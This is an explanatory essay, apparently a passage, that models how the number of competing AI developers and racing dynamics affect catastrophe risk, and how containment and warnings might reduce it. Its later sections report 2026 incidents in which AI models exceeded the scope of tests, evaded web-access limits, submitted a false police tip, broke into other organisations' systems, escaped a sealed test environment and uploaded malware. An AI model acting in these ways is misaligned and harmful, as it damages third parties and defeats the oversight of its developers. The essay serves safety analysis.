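- The gain is r + κ(N − 1)π/N. The first part is the monthly discount rate, since money is worth more if it comes sooner. The second is the better chance of the prize, where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to win.

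Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the point at which a company is willing to wait. It accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule made all the companies wait together, none would lose ground to a rival, and the rule would account for the whole hazard. The condition would then be V ≥ r. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and π = 1/2, a racing company demands a hazard reduction of 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

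Both parts of the racing condition grow with N. With each added company, the others bear a smaller share of the hazard they cause and have one more rival from whom they could take the prize. The table shows the results.

| Companies | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
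| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth company changes nothing because four are enough to push research to its maximum, which leaves 5% for safety and none for customers. The common rule that would be best for the companies' own profits nearly halts capability research. Gan leaves out both the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else.

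### Where the 75% comes from

The figure for three companies is an assumption. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and then chose the hazard and κ so that the model would reproduce these figures for three racing companies. The model adds the comparison with other numbers of companies and with a common rule.

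That comparison depends on the probability at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing company then demands about seven times as much as the rule does, not 33 times. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because companies would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, although they do not ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

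The model is also sensitive to the length of the takeoff. If it lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, a half-share of research would again not be an equilibrium. With κ kept at 0.075, companies would race at the maximum of 95%.

### When each company brings its own hazard

In the baseline, two companies create the same total hazard as five moving at the same speed. This assumption isolates the effect of competition on behaviour, but it leaves out the most basic reason to worry about more developers, that each could fail separately. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each company has its own fixed hazard, equal to a third of the baseline total.

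If companies kept to the same pace, this version would match the formula from the simplest model, with a p of about 37%. Three companies would give 75%, four 84% and five 90%. But their pace changes too, because the condition for accepting a month of delay becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The first part no longer grows with N, because each company now bears the same share of its own hazard however many others there are. In the second part, π shrinks as companies join, because the prize stays the same size while more companies have something else to lose. With Gan's numbers, the hazard reduction a company requires before it will delay by a month is 7.5% with two companies, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five.

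Beyond three companies, each becomes slightly more careful as others join, much as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, because the extra care is too small to offset the hazard that the new companies add.

### One company's restraint

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than all the companies would by slowing down together. If one of Gan's three companies adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. The risk falls to 68% if one company cuts its research share to 10%, and to 52% if all three do.

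When one company slows down a little, its rivals may speed up. Gan shows that, with N companies, the rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value of one company, and speed up if it is less. That multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A sole rival will therefore always slow down a little, but in a larger field rivals do so only if the prize is much larger than one company's basic value.

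Better safety work also reduces risk less than one might expect, because companies respond to lower risk by going faster. Suppose every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety. The three companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the risk would fall to 54%. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If safety research instead became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once companies sped up.

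### Publishing every discovery

In this model, a common rule removes the incentive to race, and so would immediate publication of every company's discoveries about capability. All the companies would then work from one shared frontier, and none could get ahead. A company that did more research would end the takeoff sooner for everyone and add to a hazard that everyone shares. Its only reason to do so would be the discount rate, which it would weigh against the whole hazard, so its condition would be V ≥ r, the same as under the common rule.

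Gan describes this as an ideal and lists three ways real releases fall short. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. Companies keep some research private. And foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever is published. With κ at 0.075, a delay that gives a company even a three-month lead multiplies its odds against each rival by 1.25.

The model takes the number of companies as given, so it cannot show that open publication also helps newcomers. Bergal favoured secrecy because of this effect. Publishing everything might calm a race between three companies but also help thirty more to enter it.

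### Stopping for fear of a common disaster

In Gan's model, each company picks one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot slow down when a rival does or punish a rival that speeds up. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows companies to slow down when a rival does, and its result is more hopeful.

Two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can strike only while the leader is still advancing, as though reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger it. Progress raises a company's own profits and lowers its rival's. At first the gain from progress outweighs the danger, so each company continues whatever its rival does. As the technology becomes more dangerous, each company eventually prefers to stop, provided the other does too.

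If two companies both know that they are rational, and each can see at once whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where a company with no rivals would prefer to stop. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race against, will prefer to stop too. They don't need a rule or agreement. The argument extends to larger groups, because each company that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice, until only one is left.

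Companies that stop in this way may still have taken enormous risks. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company gains at a rate of 0.3 from improving its own technology, plus up to 1 more from taking market share. Two equally advanced companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 + 1 × (1 − 1/2), or 0.8 per unit of time. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of companies. The figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI.

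| Companies | Hazard at which the last one stops, at most | Probability that disaster has struck by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 78% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 92% |

The first rival causes most of the loss of restraint. A company with no competitors has no market share to gain, while one of two equal competitors can gain half the market and one of ten can gain nine-tenths. Each later entrant pushes the stopping point further out, but by less than the one before.

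Everything so far assumes that a company's decision to stop is visible immediately. If rivals take time to notice, a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, an equilibrium appears in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In a version with constant risk, that equilibrium exists if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

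where λ is the hazard, r the discount rate, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With Fudenberg and Koh's values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time, or 15 years if the unit is a year. That is a generous limit, but the assumed danger is extreme. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within 12 months. The formula also applies only if the hazard is greater than α. If it is smaller, neither company has a reason to stop at all.

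### When companies do not trust each other

A company may also suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome then depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational. With the values above and an average delay of two units, the formulas give these ranges:

- Below about 9%, both companies race until disaster strikes, even if both are in fact rational.

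- Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may all stop at once or may never stop, depending on what each expects of the other.

- Above 17%, a company is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. Two rational companies may still race forever, but the chance of that falls quickly as trust grows. It is below 5% when each gives the other a 50% chance of being rational.

Faster detection does not always help. It makes a rival more likely to follow a company that stops first, but it also means a company loses less by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Suppose each company gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. Both can then stop at the same moment if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below about 0.6, it becomes worthwhile for one company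 to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow.

These thresholds, which look easy to meet, apply only to rational companies. A reckless company carries on regardless, which makes disaster certain in this model. The simplest formula applies again here. If each company independently has a 90% chance of being rational, the probability that at least one is reckless is 19% with two companies and 65% with ten. More companies also make it harder for each to trust the rest. The chance that all of a company's rivals are rational, so that its restraint is not wasted, is 90% with one rival and 39% with nine.

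The results would also change if the danger continued after progress stopped. Fudenberg and Koh point out that only increases in the risk would then discourage companies from going on, since stopping would not remove the risk they already faced. A severe but constant danger could not end the race. It could even prolong the race, because companies that expected to be wiped out anyway would have little left to protect.

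### Slowing to the speed of safety

Most proposals are about slowing down rather than stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two companies that can change their speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike, and pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

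To keep pace with safety is to give up some growth. A company that slows down alone gives up profit growth at a rate of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down as well, it saves (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress would have reduced its profits. The net cost of slowing down together is therefore only (1 − g)(α − β). These two amounts separate three cases:

- If the hazard above the threshold is below (1 − g)(α − β), even slowing down together is not worthwhile, and the companies race.

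- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, each company would slow down at least for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose full-speed progress raises a company's own profits at a rate of 50% a year (α) and lowers its rival's at 45% a year (β), and safety advances half as fast as capability could. The companies then always race if the hazard is below 2.5% a year, and may either race or pace if it is between 2.5% and 25%. This middle range is wide because most of what each company gains from progress comes at its rival's expense.

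Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in this example, the two boundaries would fall to 0.5% and 5%, because companies would give up much less growth by keeping pace with safety. This is nearly the reverse of Gan's finding that companies use up part of any safety improvement by racing faster. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid danger by moving no faster than safety does, whereas Gan's model has no safe speed, only a rate at which the danger falls.

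In the middle range, the threat of a race holds the companies back. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race permanently. The threat works only if each company can see what its rival is doing. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed delay during which a rival's progress stays hidden. A company that secretly sped up would gain a lead before its rival could respond.

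The next table gives the longest delay at which pacing can be sustained in the same example, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a constant hazard whenever the leader is above the safety threshold.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest hidden period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |

Companies can tolerate a delay of years in seeing each other's internal progress if they think the danger is grave, but only months if they think it is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

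The average hazard in Gan's three-company race is about 0.9 a year, far above the 25% at which permanent racing stops being an equilibrium in this example. That much danger would be more than enough to make Fudenberg and Koh's companies hold back. The comparison is rough, because the two models describe danger and profit differently, but it suggests that Gan's pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that companies cannot react to one another. If companies can react, a pledge to slow down may hold because breaking it would restart the race.

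Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume that companies know the hazard and agree about it, which leaves out the unilateralist's curse. If one company believed the hazard was 2% a year and its rival believed it was 10%, the first would race, and no threat from the second would deter it. Someone would also have to identify the safety threshold, which nobody can currently measure. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two companies, so it doesn't show how the boundaries would move with three or ten.

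### Racing in the laboratory

There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Participants always played in pairs, so the experiment cannot show what happens when more competitors join.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were tied. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

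Two players who always chose safety would expect about 59 points each over a race of average length. If both always chose the unsafe option, they would expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. A pair at the highest risk level therefore had much to gain from restraint.

Before their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than the other two groups.

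The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned, so they are weaker evidence. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind were also more likely to take risks, but this result is less secure than the study's title suggests. It applied when both players had chosen safety in the previous round, and it was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

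The tendency to copy an unsafe opponent fits the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each company's restraint depends on the other's. But the experiment did not test whether fear of a common disaster, which makes restraint possible in that model, would make people hold back. Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people take private gambles to win a race, since a player's unsafe choices put only that player's own winnings at risk and losers faced no danger.

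*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game and added versions with three, four and five players. In the two-player game, the models' share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human players. People differed from each other far more than copies of any one model did.

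Of the two experiments, only this one varied the number of competitors, and it found no steady rise or fall in unsafe choices as the group grew from three to five. The races with three to five players used two OpenAI models, with 90 races for each model. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices about 25% of the time after the first round, and GPT-5.4-nano about 84%. In the two-player game, the figures for the first five rounds were 17% and 54%. The higher rates in the larger games may not be due to the extra players, because the payoffs per round also differed and the figures cover different rounds. Pham and colleagues call their multiplayer results exploratory and do not claim that adding a player caused any change.

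The effect of falling behind also depended on the instructions. With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last.

Such models may also follow the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. More capable models may do much better, but a model's choices in a game are weak evidence of how a company's directors would behave, and neither experiment supports a firm claim about the number of developers. The earlier experiments by Lewis and colleagues did vary group size, but they studied honest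 mistakes, not competition.

### The calls to pace the frontier

These questions became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. An open letter with more than 1,300 signatories urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. If pacing also kept rivals out, it could add to the danger of concentrated power.

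In Fudenberg and Koh's models, public support from four leaders is useful because it gives each company evidence that the others may see the danger the same way, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do. In the middle range of risk, every company prefers pacing but racing is still an equilibrium, so a company can sincerely call for a slowdown and keep racing until it sees the others slow down. The benefit also depends on the size of the slowdown. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which still leaves most of it.

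On 29 September, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and how well aligned they are

- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works

- an independent outside auditor or evaluator

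- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't change the race, since each company gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies devote more to safety, but in the model the risk with three racing companies is still 54% even when safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 25%. Turning the four layers into law, which the text mentions as a possibility, would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own speed.

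Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that the accord could also help companies keep a promise to slow down. Outside auditors see systems before their release. If they told the other companies how far each one had got, companies could hide their progress for less time, which would make secret racing less attractive. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, but they could share this information at the regular meetings it commits them to hold on safety standards. Gan warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, though an agreement about safety or the pace of research is different from one about prices.

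The accord also covers only its signatories, and four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not sign it: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races until it has caught up, and the leader waits for it only if safety is not too far behind. If the leaders did slow down, more companies would therefore catch up with them over time, and each company would have to watch the progress of more rivals and trust their judgement of the danger.

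## Whether the first serious failure would be final

Even if developers don't restrain themselves, the simplest formula may overstate the risk, because it assumes that every failure is a catastrophe and that nobody learns from earlier failures.

### Stopping a failure in time

Let c be the probability of containment, meaning that someone stops a given failure before it becomes a catastrophe. A developer then causes a catastrophe only if it fails, with probability p, and nobody contains the failure, with probability 1 − c. The aggregate risk becomes

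P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

If 100 developers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure, containment that works 90% of the time lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 63% to 9.5%. The examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.

Containing 90% of failures has the same effect as cutting every developer's risk tenfold, so a tenfold increase in the number of developers cancels it. With 1,000 developers, the probability of catastrophe, P, is back at 63%. To keep P at 10%, the share of failures contained, c, would have to be about 90% for 100 developers, 99% for 1,000 and 99.9% for 10,000.

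The formula assumes that each attempt at containment succeeds or fails independently. Containment may instead depend on a fact that is the same for every attempt, such as whether anyone can shut down a system that has copied itself across the internet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that containment always works and a 10% chance that it never does. With 1,000 developers, P would then be 10% instead of 63%, because at least one developer almost certainly has a serious failure, but it causes a catastrophe only if containment is impossible.

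### Developers as each other's defenders

If developers can stop each other's failures, c rises with the number of developers. Suppose each of the other developers independently has a 5% chance of stopping a given failure. The failure gets past all n − 1 of them with probability 0.95^(n − 1), so

P = 1 − (1 − p × 0.95^(n − 1))^n

With p at 1%, P is 1% for one developer, about 7% for twenty and 0.6% for a hundred. The number of possible failures grows in proportion to n, while the chance that a failure gets past every defender shrinks exponentially. As a result, P rises until there are about 20 developers, then declines, and first drops below 1% at 89.

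If defenders are weaker, P peaks at a higher value and at a larger number of developers. If each defender had only a 1% chance of stopping a failure, the most dangerous number of developers would be about 100, at which P would be 31%. An industry with a handful of developers would therefore become more dangerous as others joined, until there were about 100, and would then become safer, much as in Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model of nuclear proliferation.

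This reversal disappears if the defenders share the flaw that caused the failure. Developers would probably rely on their own AI systems to detect and fight a dangerous one, and a shared flaw could disable those systems when they were needed. If every developer's systems fail whenever one developer's do, P stays at 1% however many developers there are.

The reversal also disappears if attack is much easier than defence, as Byrnes suspects. If each defender had a 0.1% chance of stopping a failure, the aggregate risk with a hundred developers would be 60%, almost as high as with no defence.

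Even a modest chance of either problem removes most of the benefit. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that nobody can stop any failure. Otherwise, each of the other developers has a 5% chance of stopping a given failure.

| Developers | No defence | Each defender has a 5% chance | 10% chance that defence is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
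| 100 | 63% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 10% |

### Learning from a failure that people survive

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n naive, partly because a developer may see a failed attempt at a catastrophe and react, which changes the odds for every later attempt. The paper is about a single developer that wants to show that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and n is the number of subsystems in one deployment, such as a model together with the software that monitors it.

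Under an extreme policy, the developer switches off all its systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

The same reasoning applies to separate developers. Suppose the first failure is catastrophic with probability s, and otherwise makes every developer stop or fix the flaw. Then

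P = s(1 − (1 − p)^n)

If developers learn enough from the first serious failure to prevent another, the probability of a catastrophe (P) can't exceed the probability that a serious failure is catastrophic (s), however many developers there are. If each of 1,000 developers has a 1% chance of a serious failure (p) and s is 20%, P is 20%. If nobody learned from failures and each one had its own 20% chance of being catastrophic, P would be 86%. With ten developers, learning would hardly matter, because a second failure is unlikely anyway. P would be 1.9% with learning and 2.0% without it.

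Developers may also ignore a warning. Let w be the probability that a failure people survive makes everyone stop or fix the flaw. If failures continue until either a catastrophe or a successful warning ends them, the probability that the catastrophe comes first is

s / (s + (1 − s)w)

This formula is from Clymer and colleagues, in different notation. They divide the chance that an attempt succeeds by the chance that it either succeeds or gets caught. The table adjusts for the limited number of developers and again uses a p of 1% and an s of 20%.

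| Chance that a warning works (w) | P with 100 developers | P with 1,000 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 17% | 67% |
| 0% | 18% | 86% |

Learning also takes time. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems that misbehave at the same time could overwhelm a developer's controls before the developer can respond. Suppose the 1,000 developers deploy their systems in ten groups of 100, and nobody can react until a whole group has deployed. P then rises from 20% to 29%, even if every warning works.

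The AI systems may learn as well. A system that tries something and isn't caught may find out how the controls work and do better next time. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that developers allow a system several practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

Nobody has measured s, and it probably depends on how capable AI is when the first failure happens. MIRI's argument that developers must succeed the first time implies that s is close to 100% for superintelligence. Learning would then not help, and the original formula would apply. If weaker systems fail first, s could be small. But a fix may not carry over to more capable systems, so developers might need a new warning for each generation.

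A developer that catches a dangerous attempt can switch off all its own systems but not its rivals'. A warning works across an industry only if somebody notices the failure, the other developers hear about it, and they act. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, w would be 51% and P with 1,000 developers would be 33%. If each had a 50% chance, P would be 63%.

### Whether anyone notices

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well these steps work. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

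- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw

- submitting sensitive forms on real websites

- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee

- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching webpages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and informed the White House and each agency involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

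One of the forms belonged to a Philadelphia police tip line for unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, submitted a false tip there on 18 July (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to find out (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), and the police complained that nobody had told them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

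How much a two-month delay matters depends on how often failures happen. Suppose there are so many developers that a failure is bound to happen eventually, each failure has a 20% chance of being catastrophic, and every developer stops two months after the first failure. If failures occur once a year on average, the delay raises the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to about 23%. If they occur once a month, it raises the chance to about 46%, because several more failures may happen before developers stop.

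A false tip is far less serious than a failure that could cause a catastrophe. An AI system that tried to seize power might be much easier to spot, or it might hide its actions far better, so the delay is a poor guide to how quickly a developer would notice such an attempt. But the most useful warnings come while systems are still too weak to do much damage, and those may well be minor events that are easy to miss.

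Anthropic also overlooked a more serious case. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. The company found that incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious, and the false tip came to light only later.

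Detection can also fail even when an automated monitor works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's monitors flagged flawed training tasks, some of which allowed a model to cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some of the valid flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Outsiders may notice problems that a developer misses. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings in August.

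### Whether the warning reaches other developers

On 21 July, according to Android Authority, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment and had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this led Anthropic, a competitor, to review its own tests that month, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet.

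Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published the three incidents it had found. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Android Authority, fifteen systems downloaded and ran malware that one of the models had uploaded.

This is good evidence that one developer can learn quickly from another's failure. The lessons also spread to other organisations. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt stricter practices, including sealed test environments and real-time monitoring. The AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, stopped doing so as standard practice.

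But this depended on OpenAI choosing to publish. A developer that kept its incidents secret would warn nobody and might look safer than one that disclosed them. Disclosures can also leave out what other developers most need to know. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Public databases have the same limitation. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry called *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Its AI-generated summary places the incidents between April and July 2026 and leaves out the January incident, which Anthropic had not yet made public.

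The law mainly requires developers to report incidents that have already done serious harm. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the false tip and the break-ins would probably not have qualified. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

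These duties would add little to the kind of learning in the formula. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline doesn't help developers notice incidents sooner. Both laws also require developers to report to a government rather than to each other, and California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. A rule that made developers warn each other about near misses would help more, though an attacker could use a detailed warning to repeat the incident.

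### Whether a warning slows the race

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests and most of the training. Anthropic also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

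When Anthropic replayed the incidents with newer models, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The learning formula, however, assumes that the flaw is fixed completely.

Tan argues that even a limited disaster would probably not slow the race. In his two-developer model, deployment costs I, a safe system is worth V, and the system is safe with probability π. An unsafe system costs both developers D. The loser of the race gets a share S of the value, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The two payoffs are

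Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000, π is 90% and S is zero. A developer's expected payoff is −20 if it deploys first and −100 if its rival does. If a warning then leads both developers to believe that a catastrophe would be ten times worse, the payoffs fall to −920 and −1,000, but the advantage of deploying first is still 80. The warning would also raise the saviour premium for any developer that thinks its own system is safer.

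Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. The state then expects to suffer the harm of war only if it strikes first, so the greater that harm would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes.

A warning could still matter if it changed developers' estimates of π, the probability that a system is safe. If both lowered their estimates to 50%, the advantage of going first would fall from 80 to 40, because the winner would be less likely to collect the prize. The advantage would disappear only if their estimates fell below 10%, so developers would have to become extremely pessimistic before they stopped.

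The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser could expect more than about 44% of the value, neither developer in the example would want to go first. Tan therefore suggests that developers agree to share the prize, or that regulators make a developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He thinks a warning would slow the race if it was severe enough to prompt such measures.

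The cancellation, like the saviour premium, also requires that somebody deploys in any case. If there is a probability q that the rival also holds back, waiting may prevent the catastrophe altogether, and going first is better only if

πV − I > q(1 − π)D

when S is zero. In the example, a developer would wait if it thought its rival was more than 80% likely to hold back too. After the warning that made D ten times larger, 8% would be enough. A warning could therefore slow the race a great deal if developers already had some reason to expect mutual restraint.

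Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two developers, since the loss still appears in everyone's payoff, but he leaves a full model of that case to later work. More rivals would make it harder to escape the cancellation by waiting, because all of them would have to hold back. Before the warning, a developer with nine independent rivals would need to think each one about 98% likely to hold back. After the warning, the figure would fall to about 76%.
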